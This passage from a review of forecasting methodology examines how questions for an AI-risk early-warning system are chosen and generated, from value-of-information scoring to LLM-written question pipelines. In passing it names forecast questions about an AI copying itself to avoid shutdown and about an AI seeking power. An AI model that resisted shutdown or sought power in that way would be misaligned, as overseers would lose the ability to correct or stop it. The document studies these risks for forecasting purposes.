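$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U|\text{not } c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

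KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between a new belief and an old one. For a yes-or-no event with new probability $q$ and old probability $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This measure is zero if the belief doesn't change, and it grows as the belief moves. The VOI is its average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. The VOI also equals the improvement the forecaster expects in her logarithmic score on the ultimate question. Karger and colleagues recommended that score for rare events.

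Someone who is already almost sure about $U$ has little left to learn, so all her VOIs will be tiny. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the most that anyone with her present belief could learn, which is what she would get from an oracle who told her the answer to the ultimate question. This maximum is the entropy of $U$:

$$H(U) = -P(U)\ln P(U) - (1-P(U))\ln(1-P(U))$$

A question at 100% of the maximum is as good as the oracle, and a question at 0% is useless.

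Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 5%, which makes the maximum 0.199. She thinks an indicator has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 20%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to 3.3%. Then

$$\text{VOI} = 0.1 \times 0.1398 + 0.9 \times 0.0033 \approx 0.0169$$

which is about 8.5% of the maximum.

Now suppose she considers something far more alarming. It would raise her estimate to 50%, but she gives it only a 0.1% chance. If it doesn't happen, her estimate hardly moves, from 5% to 4.95%. This time

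$$\text{VOI} = 0.001 \times 0.8304 + 0.999 \times 0.000002 \approx 0.0008$$

or about 0.4% of the maximum, a twentieth of the score of the milder indicator. Even if the event would make extinction certain, it would score only 1.5%.

This is reasonable if she is right about the 0.1%. But the calculation uses her present beliefs, so any mistake in them affects which questions she chooses. Forecasters who underestimate a danger may give low scores to the questions about it that they most need to ask. If the event really had a 10% chance, and she knew it, her estimate of extinction would be about 9.5% and the same question would score about 21% of the maximum, well above the indicator that ranked ahead of it.

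Unlikely events can still score well, though. One superforecaster in the study gave the lockout question only a 0.5% chance of resolving Yes, but said that a Yes would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, the question scored 25% of the maximum, which was remarkably high, because a 0.5% chance of a 10% risk comes to 0.05%, or half of their total 0.1% risk. In the example above, that share is 40% for the milder indicator and 1% for the alarming one. VOI can therefore pick out an improbable event if somebody already regards it as a main route to disaster, but it can't rank an event that nobody has proposed, because there is no $P(c)$ to put into the formula.

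The ranking also depends heavily on the ultimate question. In the code for another of its studies, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but learning whether it happened would not change her 3%, so the VOI of the cyberattack question is zero. A health minister would presumably still want to know the answer. If extinction is the only ultimate question, ordinary disasters matter to the ranking only as evidence about extinction. An organisation that wants warning of both would need to rank its questions at least twice.

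### Nine times as informative

Careful ratings of all 75 questions would have taken each superforecaster about 25 hours, at 20 minutes a question, so the researchers first asked eight superforecasters for snap judgments of about a minute each. They used these judgments and a separate ranking meant to represent the experts to draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters then gave slower ratings to 13 questions from the interviews and ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts rated some of the same questions, but only four to six rated each one. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

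| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of voting, money, movement or housing by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
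| Developers shut down a costly AI by 2050 because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% | Not asked |
| An AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A language model beats a top grandmaster at chess by 2028 | Platforms | 0.00% | Not asked |

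("Aligned" here means that an AI system reliably does what its developers intend.)

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 40 (p = .025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven, but that gap could more easily have occurred by chance (p = .10).

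Much of the nine-fold advantage comes from one superforecaster, who scored the lockout question at 25%. Without that answer, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions for 2030 would be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones. The researchers kept the answer because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That is fair, but nobody can tell from this sample how big the faction is. No two questions differed by a statistically significant amount, so their order in the table means very little.

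The popular questions were also easy to beat, because platforms and their users have other reasons for choosing questions. One of the ten was about whether AI could generate a decent film on request. McCaslin and colleagues admit that people who look for informative questions should find better ones than people who don't. A harder test would give a few experienced question writers the same instructions and budget, but not the trees.

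VOI counts learning in either direction, so a high score doesn't show whether an event would be good or bad news. Experts said on average that a lockout by 2030 would nearly double the risk of extinction. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader wondered why, since a warning shot might reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. The authors replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that this sort of warning shot might not provoke much of a reaction. They added that a similar group had said it would lower its estimates after warning shots that killed many people or did enormous damage.

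Answers to the highest-rated questions may all provide the same information, so the superforecasters also estimated the risk of extinction under every combination of answers to four of them. On average, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as they did at the time if all four bad things happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Four questions have a manageable 16 combinations, but ten would have 1,024.

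### What experts asked about and platforms didn't

The interviews also show roughly what the platforms were missing. McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 questions about AI with dates of 2027 or later, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, and sorted these and the interview questions by topic. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview set and 7% on the platforms, while alignment made up 20% and 12%. The platforms gave a larger share to the growth of AI's abilities and funding (48% against 36%) and to society, politics and economics (33% against 24%).

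One researcher then compared each of the experts' 31 ideas about alignment with existing platform questions. Existing questions covered one idea completely, another mostly and twelve partly. Twelve more were mostly uncovered, and five had no counterpart. Metaculus already had a question that matched one idea almost word for word, about an AI accident that kills more than a hundred people or does a billion dollars of damage. But no question came close to one expert's hope that the next generation of AI researchers would take alignment seriously. Ideas about AI systems that seek power or deceive people were especially poorly covered, with only two platform questions on the theme.

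Coverage is 45% if partly relevant questions count and 6% if they don't. The researchers chose alignment for this check because the platforms seemed to neglect it, so both figures are probably too low for AI questions in general. McCaslin, who did the rating, had also conducted 11 of the interviews, and nobody independently repeated her judgments. An idea counted as covered only if a single existing question captured it, even if two questions together would have captured it.

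The experts' ideas also don't cover everything that matters. The researchers found the experts through their funders and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%. People with other worries would have produced different gaps.

### How far to trust the ratings

The same superforecasters gave the snap judgments and, two months later, the slower ones. Their two sets of VOI scores for the 2030 questions had a correlation of 0.03, or almost none. Every superforecaster first gave the question about deep learning revenue a VOI of zero, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the slower judgments. The superforecaster who later scored the lockout question at 25% had first scored it at 1.8%, and the same person's score for a question about extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, although the wording of that question had changed.

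Scores for the later questions were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.99, but one extreme rating that hardly changed probably accounts for much of that correlation.

These figures matter because the snap judgments helped to decide which questions went forward. For 2030, relying on them was almost the same as choosing at random. This makes the nine-fold result slightly more impressive, since the shortlist can't have gained much from the screening, but it also means that the researchers may have rejected better questions than the ones they kept. There is some direct evidence that they did. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for them in the screening. The researchers also added a randomly chosen question from the rejected half, about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the real experts ranked it second of the seven they rated for 2030.

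Conditional forecasts are hard to make, even with 20 minutes. Someone might give extinction a 5% chance, an indicator a 40% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if the indicator happens. Each number looks sensible alone, but the last two imply an extinction risk of at least $0.4 \times 0.2 = 8\%$, which is more than the 5% given. Participants often made this mistake, and the survey software prompted them to revise. The software couldn't check whether they knew how a future event would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying them again as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their forecasts change in the way they said they would.

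The other obstacle is the amount of work involved. The researchers needed more than 20 expert interviews, a writing team and many hours of forecasting to produce 75 questions, and had the resources to rate only 13 of them properly. They recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions. Experts were happy to talk about their worries for an hour, but much less keen to fill in probabilities afterwards.

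### Questions that would settle a disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a related project, which it calls an adversarial collaboration. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The groups had to find questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, whose answers would change each side's mind about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eight superforecasters who rated the conditional trees questions also took part, so the two studies are not independent.

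A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.1%, and some event would lead each to double their estimate. If it happened, both would learn a lot, but their estimates would be 40% and 0.2%. The institute therefore uses a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two people disagree now minus how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer.

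It is hard for a question to score well on this measure. Each person's present estimate is an average of what she would believe after a Yes and after a No, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, the gap between their estimates after the answer will, on average, equal the gap now. We can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. The institute found that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the dispute about 2100.

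Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that the arguments hadn't caused the change. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A Yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations before they believed theoretical arguments, and a No would reassure the other group. But the institute expected the best such question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

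Looking for disagreement has one clear advantage over VOI for choosing a warning system's questions. It gives weight to dangers that one side takes seriously and the other dismisses, whereas VOI averaged over a panel of sceptics would rank many of them near the bottom. The institute also proposes looking for "red and green flags", events that would change one side's view a great deal but are very unlikely to happen. This drops $P(c)$ from the ranking, so surprises would no longer score low just because they are unlikely. But countless unlikely events would frighten people, and without $P(c)$ it is hard to rank one above another.

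### From scenarios to indicators

Both of these studies depend on people saying how far an event would change their minds. In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, launched Foretell, a forecasting site that did not require this. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains the site's method, which follows Tetlock's proposal for clusters of short-term questions that together show which of several possible futures is approaching.

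They began with scenarios for 2025 that differed in whether tensions between the United States and China rose or fell and whether the American AI industry boomed or declined. They broke each scenario down into predictors (trends that should come before it) and found measurable quantities for each predictor. For rising tensions, the quantities were trade between the two countries, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students, then predicted the future values.

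Page and colleagues were interested in how far the crowd's forecast departed from the existing trend. They projected the historical figures forward and calculated

$$\text{trend departure} = \frac{\text{crowd forecast} - \text{projection from past data}}{\text{width of the projection's 95\% interval}}$$

with the sign set so that a positive number supports the predictor. For example, the crowd expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below its projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. Averaging this with 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for the incursions gives 0.6 for rising tensions as a whole. The largest departure by far was 5.2, for remote jobs in software engineering, during the first year of the pandemic.

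The method makes gradual change easy to notice. It can also settle arguments. *Just Released CSET Paper* (Page, 2022) describes a later exercise that used it to arbitrate between experts on the future of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley. An early CSET analysis found signs that the crowd could tell when a quantity would leave its trend, but only 16 questions had resolved by then. Foretell has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose *Issue Decomposition* traces the initiative's current way of breaking down policy concerns to this work.

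Scenario decomposition has two weaknesses as protection against surprises. First, Page and colleagues left out the scenario in which tensions fell and the AI industry declined, because they and the experts they consulted thought it unlikely. This excludes unlikely events much as the 10% rule does, but it removes a whole family of questions at once. Second, a quantity can depart from its trend only if it has a history, so the method excludes any kind of event that has never happened. The published example used 11 quantities, including technology companies' revenue, job adverts for machine learning and military research contracts, but none measured what AI systems could do.

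### Attempts to automate the search

McCaslin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models might do some of this work. Cheap AI forecasters could in principle rate all 75 questions carefully, so nobody would have to discard most of them after a minute's thought. Two papers from autumn 2026 test models on the separate task of finding good indicators, which both papers call cruxes.

*CruxBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which a model receives an ultimate question with a distant date and has to propose several yes-or-no questions that will resolve sooner. The benchmark scores each proposed question by VOI, comparing a forecasting platform's forecast of the ultimate question just before the proposed question resolves with its forecast afterwards. This avoids the biggest weakness of the conditional trees study, because the forecasters had actually learned the answer and didn't have to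 imagine how they would react to it.

Each question gets only one answer. If the indicator happens, the platform shows what forecasters believe after a Yes but not what they would have believed after a No, so the score from a single question is unreliable. Scores over many questions are more reliable, because likely answers occur often and unlikely ones rarely, in the proportions that the VOI formula requires. They are good enough to compare models, even if they reveal little about any particular indicator. Other news can also move the forecast on the same day, and if a platform's users neglect the ultimate question, its forecast will not change, however important the answer was.

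*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) is about whether a model can identify in advance the cruxes of its own forecasts, meaning the smaller questions those forecasts will depend on. Finding the cruxes means having the model make the same forecast many times and looking for the beliefs that vary along with the answer. For example, a model forecasting whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy might mention the airline's cash position every time. But if its belief about the cash is the same every time, that belief can't explain why some of its forecasts are higher than others, so it isn't a crux.

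Models asked directly for their cruxes did worse than a random shuffle. The comparison covered four families of models and two sources of forecasting problems, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model. Reading the reasoning behind a single forecast also typically missed many of the cruxes. These cruxes are part of a model's existing beliefs rather than future events that would change them, so the result doesn't show that models would write bad indicators. But it suggests caution about taking anyone's account of what would change their mind at face value, including the accounts experts gave in the conditional trees interviews.

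Having the model make the forecast many times should help. But if a danger appears in none of its forecasts, they can't differ over it, and it won't show up as a crux.

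## Writing questions automatically with language models

The conditional trees study needed 24 interviews and a team of eight writers to produce 75 questions. The forecasting company FutureSearch produced 14,073 questions over six days in the autumn of 2025. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, in which language models do every step from proposing a question to deciding the answer.

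FutureSearch wanted the questions for testing AI forecasters, which requires a great many. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes roughly 340 questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* puts the number needed to tell a good forecaster from a great one at more than 1,000. Earlier automated systems could produce that many from regularly published data, such as weather records and share prices, but the questions were repetitive and often trivial.

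### From a news article to a resolved question

Each question starts from a seed, a piece of text that supplies its subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,500 seeds. Of these, 1,800 were news articles from GDELT, a project that tracks events around the world, and 200 were articles from the news archive Media Cloud. The other 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index.

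The seeds are used because, without them, models proposed subjects that were too broad to settle or too far from current events. When FutureSearch asked for a varied list of ideas, the models tended to repeat themselves. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes an older method, which gave the model only a category and some tags and asked for a question about each tag.

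An AI agent with web search reads the seed and proposes up to seven draft questions. Earlier versions without web search produced questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its operators had already delayed it to 2026. These versions also invented sources for the answers.

Another agent then writes the resolution criteria. It is instructed to define every important term, name a source that is certain to exist at the deadline, and make sure a person could check the answer in about ten minutes. (Metaculus allows its administrators 15 minutes.) If the subject is too vague, the agent can look for a measurable substitute. In the prompt's example, a question about war between China and Taiwan becomes one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much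 easier to define than "war".

Four more agents, called verifiers, check the result. One judges whether research and good judgment would improve a forecast on the question. Another looks for ambiguity, and a third considers whether an AI agent could find the answer later. A question had to get the top mark on all three checks to be kept. The fourth verifier makes a quick forecast to catch trivial questions. Bosse and colleagues had planned to discard questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

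Software then grouped the surviving questions by content, and a model looked for duplicates within each group. About 11% of the questions, 1,499 of 14,073, remained after the verifiers and the search for duplicates. Discarding so many is practical because models are better at checking questions than at writing them, and because FutureSearch says the process still costs far less than forecasting the questions at an expert level.

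All the questions had deadlines between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. Their answers differed on 131 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled those.

### How good the questions are

An expert forecaster carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and decided that three needed annulment. Bosse and colleagues started from the assumption that every annulment rate was equally likely, which turns three in 100 into an estimate of

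$$\frac{3+1}{100+2} \approx 3.9\%$$

They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a leading platform run by people, and conclude that the system does better.

That rate is impressive for a machine, but the comparison with Metaculus is rough. The 95% interval for FutureSearch's rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. There was also less than three months for something to go wrong with FutureSearch's questions, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years. On the other hand, one of the three annulments happened because a US government shutdown interrupted data collection, which is hard to blame on the question writer.

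The same sample gives an estimated error rate of 4.9% for the automatic resolver. It got two answers plainly wrong and answered two questions that it should have annulled. It annulled only five of the full set of 1,499 questions, while the rate in the sample implies about 45. Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini, which tended to rely on snippets from Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so people would need about 325 hours to resolve the whole set.

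The resolver had the most trouble with obscure events that didn't happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, it would have been widely reported, so a lack of news is good evidence for No. That reasoning fails when the question is whether the US Treasury will add at least five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, because that could easily go unreported. Many questions about AI risk have the same problem, because a company may not disclose what its models did.

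FutureSearch also asked outside experts to rate 149 of the questions that remained after the system had discarded about 89% of those it wrote. The experts accepted 75.2%, rejected 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

### A professional question writer's test

Towards the end of 2025, Good Judgment ran a less formal test, in which the models did much worse. Its staff wrote a detailed prompt asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, reports that all four did badly. Gemini's questions relied on somebody publishing exact casualty counts and troop positions to the kilometre. Claude wrote a question about sanctions with a 50% threshold but no way to measure the percentage. Grok's questions also required more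 information than was available, and often nobody could settle them until long after the fighting had ended. ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto Security Council resolutions.

Adler leads Good Judgment's question team and acknowledges that he writes questions for a living, so he has a reason to hope the models fail. He gives no scores and doesn't say how many questions he read. But his criticisms are specific, and most are easy to check against the questions he describes.

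His results are compatible with FutureSearch's, because he judged unfiltered questions, while the annulment figure covers only the best 11% of those FutureSearch's models wrote. The verifiers are supposed to filter out questions with no available data. The war in Ukraine is also a harder subject than many in FutureSearch's set, which included how many points the Haas team would score in Formula 1. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both tests, so unfiltered questions are probably better now.

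His complaint about ChatGPT is more awkward for FutureSearch, because annulment rates can't detect the problem. A question on whether the Security Council will condemn Russia is clear and will resolve No without dispute, but it is a poor question because everyone knows the answer. FutureSearch found something similar in its own set. Questions on whether a large institution would do what it had just announced, within about three months, passed every verifier but almost always resolved No, because governments and bodies like the European Union are slow.

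One of FutureSearch's experiments comes closer to measuring whether models can write useful questions. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions whose answers should help with the main one. A model researched and forecast the smaller questions, and the forecaster then saw the results. Its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, the version with the smaller questions scored better 94% of the time. But that version also received more research, some of it two days later, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of questions.

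### The seeds determine the subjects

Bosse and colleagues had software sort the final questions into 12 groups, which a language model then named. The table gives each group's share of the questions and one example.

| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 22.5% | US regulators approve a new drug for dry eye disease |
| US government and public policy | 12.6% | US measles cases for 2025 reach 2,000 |
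| Macroeconomics and markets | 11.7% | Spain's ten-year bond yield ends the year below France's |
| International security and diplomacy | 11.2% | A NATO member shoots down a Russian drone over NATO territory |
| Court cases and investigations | 10.0% | Prosecutors file a new indictment in the case against Comey |
| Gaza war diplomacy | 8.1% | New Zealand recognises the State of Palestine |
| Sports and politics forecasts | 6.5% | Coco Gauff is the women's tennis player of the year |
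| Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather | 5.6% | The season has at least four major hurricanes |
| Iran nuclear program oversight | 4.1% | Iran gives notice that it is leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Commercial space launches and regulation | 3.9% | Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket flies a second orbital mission |
| COP30 climate negotiations | 1.9% | A decision contains the phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels" |
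| Elections and vote outcomes | 1.9% | Nitish Kumar is chief minister of Bihar at the end of the year |

None of the groups is about AI. A few questions about AI may be scattered among them, since the software had to put every question in a group. But there can't have been many, because 29 questions were enough to form a group about a single climate conference.

Bosse and colleagues started from Media Cloud articles from the previous five days and GDELT articles from the previous two weeks, without filtering by topic. In late September 2025 the news was about Gaza, Iran, hurricanes and a possible government shutdown, so the questions were too. A run in March would have produced fewer questions about hurricanes. They acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology.

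FutureSearch wanted a varied set of difficult questions about things that matter, and the table suggests that it got one. It wasn't trying to cover AI risk, and the paper lists AI development, biosecurity and geopolitical stability as subjects for future work. Still, the result shows that a capable system can write 14,073 questions and leave out a whole subject if the seeds rarely mention it.

Using articles about AI as seeds would help, but a lot of AI news is business news. Metaculus included AI among the subjects of its spring 2026 tournament, and one of the two questions it gave as typical was whether OpenAI would file to go public.

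### Rules that favour uncertain events

Even with better seeds, the system would still select for uncertain questions. Bosse and colleagues tell the drafting agent that a good forecast should fall between 5% and 95%. The agent that writes the criteria is told to aim for 30% to 70%, and the quality verifier checks for uncertainty again. This makes sense for a benchmark, which has to rank forecasters.

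The 5% cutoff is a much worse rule for a warning system. If 100 separate AI dangers each have a 2% chance of happening in a given quarter, two of them will happen on average, but the cutoff would exclude questions about all 100.

A longer deadline gets round part of the problem. Over a year, the chance of each danger rises to

$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%$$

which is enough to pass. FutureSearch needed quick answers, so it couldn't do this, but an organisation that mainly wanted warnings could.

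The agent that writes the criteria may also change a numerical threshold to make the outcome less certain, even if this weakens the original idea. Suppose the draft question is whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will close 100 hospitals by December. A forecaster might put that at well under 1%. If the agent lowers the threshold to two hospitals, the probability might move to the middle of the range, but the question would then be about the kind of attack that hospitals already deal with. A count of questions by topic would miss this change, because both versions are about AI and hospitals.

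Bosse and colleagues also want their questions to be as independent of each other as possible, so that one lucky guess can't decide who wins. A warning system would often benefit from several related questions about the same danger, like CSET's clusters of indicators, because a change in all of them at once is more convincing than a change in one.

### ForecastBench's recurring data

Language models have only a minor role in producing ForecastBench's questions. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark adds new questions every night, copying some from platforms such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and generating others by filling in templates with data from databases. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), describes using a small OpenAI model to sort the questions by subject and remove bad ones.

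The templates are efficient but narrow. One produces questions about whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than on another. Others cover share prices, interest rates, chess ratings and swimming records. The largest group uses ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest, to produce questions about whether a type of event will become more common in a particular country.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) reproduces the original paper's count of 6,402 questions by subject and source. ACLED supplied 3,220 of them, or about half. Only one of the 4,375 questions from databases was about science and technology. The other 258 questions on that subject came from the platforms, where people had thought of most of them. The mix has probably changed since 2024, but a template can't produce a question about AI unless somebody maintains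 a suitable data series.

One ACLED template produces questions about whether a country will have more than ten times as many events in the next month as its recent monthly average plus one. (Adding one stops a single event from counting as a surge in a country that normally has none.) These questions cover a sudden outbreak of violence in any country on the list, without anyone having to guess why it might happen. The template would be worth copying for AI if there were a reliable monthly count of something like reported AI accidents. Like CSET's method, though, it would not work for kinds of events with no history, because they have no average to exceed.

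### Why questions written after the event mislead

FutureSearch wrote its questions before anyone knew the answers and then waited for the outcomes. Many researchers avoid the wait by taking news articles published after a forecasting model's training ended and having another model write questions that someone could have asked beforehand. The forecasting model then tries to answer them as though the events were still in the future.

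Paleka and colleagues explain why writing questions from news articles produces a biased set. News reports mostly describe things that happened. "Schools close in Nevada" makes an article, but nobody publishes one saying that schools in Washington stayed open as usual. As a result, too many of the answers will be Yes.

The size of the bias depends on how much more often events get reported than non-events. Let $p$ be the true chance of an event, $r_1$ the chance that an article prompts a question about it if it happens, and $r_0$ the chance that an article does so if it doesn't happen. Among the questions that get written, the share with the answer Yes is

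$$\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}$$

Suppose the event has a 5% chance, and articles prompt a question about half of such events but only 1% of the non-events. Then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 72\%$$

so a forecaster who correctly says 5% each time will do terribly, and one who has worked out how the questions were made will do well. (The numbers are invented.)

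The questions also contain details that nobody would have thought of in advance. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, and another was whether a recall of apple juice would grow to 133,500 cases. A sensible forecaster would have put either at almost 0% beforehand, but both resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset these came from consists of such overly specific questions, though they admit this is a matter of judgment.

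They tested how far the wording alone gives away the answers. They trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and had it answer later ones without any news to read. It got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate from guessing. On ordinary questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the small model got only 55% and 59% right.

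Some researchers try to correct the bias by adding copies of the questions, altered to have the opposite answer. This balances the number of Yes and No answers, but the copies are as oddly specific as the originals.

Other gaps are harder to notice. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have wanted to know that revenue, and the answer, zero, would have been surprising and useful. Paleka and colleagues add that news can miss important developments. If an AI company kept an accident quiet, there would be no article from which to generate a question.

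Questions written after an event can't warn anyone of it. They also make questions seem better at covering surprises than they are, because they include only surprises that reporters had already found. Other formats have the same problem. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a model to write short-answer questions, and each answer must appear explicitly in the source article.

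FutureSearch's questions avoid this bias because the articles they were based on predate the outcomes. About 29% resolved Yes, close to the rate on Metaculus. But writing questions in advance doesn't widen the range of subjects. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes another system that uses web pages to write questions about future events, with a target of 50 questions at a time. All of them resolve within 24 hours, which gives the forecaster quick feedback but would leave a government almost no time to act. The system can also steer new questions towards the forecaster's weaknesses, which might improve detection on familiar subjects but doesn't reveal which subjects are missing. Metaculus also uses automated questions, in a series of two-week tournaments for bots, and its *MiniBench* page says that automation sacrifices some quality, including diversity.

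### Starting from research papers

If the seeds determine the subjects, a system that writes questions about AI risk should start from material about AI risk. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) does this with tools from FutureSearch. Its six sources were a report on AI agents capable of hacking, a paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete, an essay and a podcast about biological weapons, a web page about a fellowship in AI governance, and an unpublished document on laboratory leaks.

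The system cuts each document into pieces of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). For each piece, an agent looks for claims that events could prove wrong and turns them into ten draft questions, of which the best two survive. Another round scores the drafts for uncertainty, available data and difficulty. The system then gives each remaining question a priority score from 0 to 100:

$$0.25\,I + 0.25\,N + 0.20\,T + 0.10\,(S_1 + S_2 + S_3)$$

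Importance ($I$) is whether the answer would change a policy or the use of resources, neglectedness ($N$) is how little existing research covers the question, and tractability ($T$) is how feasible a meaningful forecast is. The other three terms come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. $S_1$ is higher if the answer will come soon, $S_2$ is higher if the event would be sudden rather than gradual, and $S_3$ is higher if it could arrive without warning signs.

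This scoring is quite close to what a warning system needs, because it gives credit for both neglect and surprise. Suppose a model scores a question about a sudden AI disaster at 95 for importance, 90 for neglectedness, 20 for tractability, and 30, 95 and 95 on the last three criteria. The total is about 72. A question about next year's result on a popular benchmark might get 60, 30, 90, 90, 40 and 20, for a total of about 56. The system requires at least 60, so it would keep the disaster question and drop the benchmark question.

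However, a question about the disaster might never reach that stage. The hacking report produced 75 draft questions, and the earlier round, which scored uncertainty, data and difficulty, cut them to 15 before the system considered importance. A question about an unlikely event with poor data is the kind of question that round would remove. Reversing the two rounds would be a simple improvement, but it would require more web searches, since the priority scores need them and the earlier scores apparently don't.

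The priority scores cut the 15 questions to five, and further checks cut those to three. In these checks, one agent acts as a hostile reviewer and another looks for strange cases that would break the criteria. Across all the sources, 16 questions survived, seven of them from the page about the fellowship. Hillebrandt says the system started with more than 300 drafts, but his figures for the individual sources add up to 122, and he gives none for the document on laboratory leaks. He also found two pairs of duplicates among the final 16 but kept them because they were framed differently.

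Before posting a question to Manifold, where it had created six markets by April 2026, the system searches the site for an existing version to avoid duplicates. An organisation could use the same kind of search to find dangers that no question covers, by checking each platform for every danger described in a large collection of papers. McCaslin compared 31 ideas about alignment with existing questions by hand. A program could do the same for thousands, though it would make more mistakes.

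Processing more papers need not cost much. Hillebrandt estimates that a full run across the six sources costs $15 to $30. That matches his cheapest setting, at $1 to $2 a question. The most expensive setting costs about $20 a question, or $320 for all 16 questions. At either setting, he could process dozens of papers a month for less than a few expert interviews, which cost up to $1,000 each in the conditional trees study.

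It is too early to say whether the questions are good, because their deadlines are in late 2027 and Hillebrandt doesn't report an independent review of them. A model generated the importance scores without estimating the probabilities needed to calculate the value of information. A person still had to choose the six documents. Hillebrandt also notes that a paper with few concrete predictions yields few usable questions. A paper that carefully describes a new danger but makes no predictions, which is often the honest way to write about something new, would therefore contribute very little.

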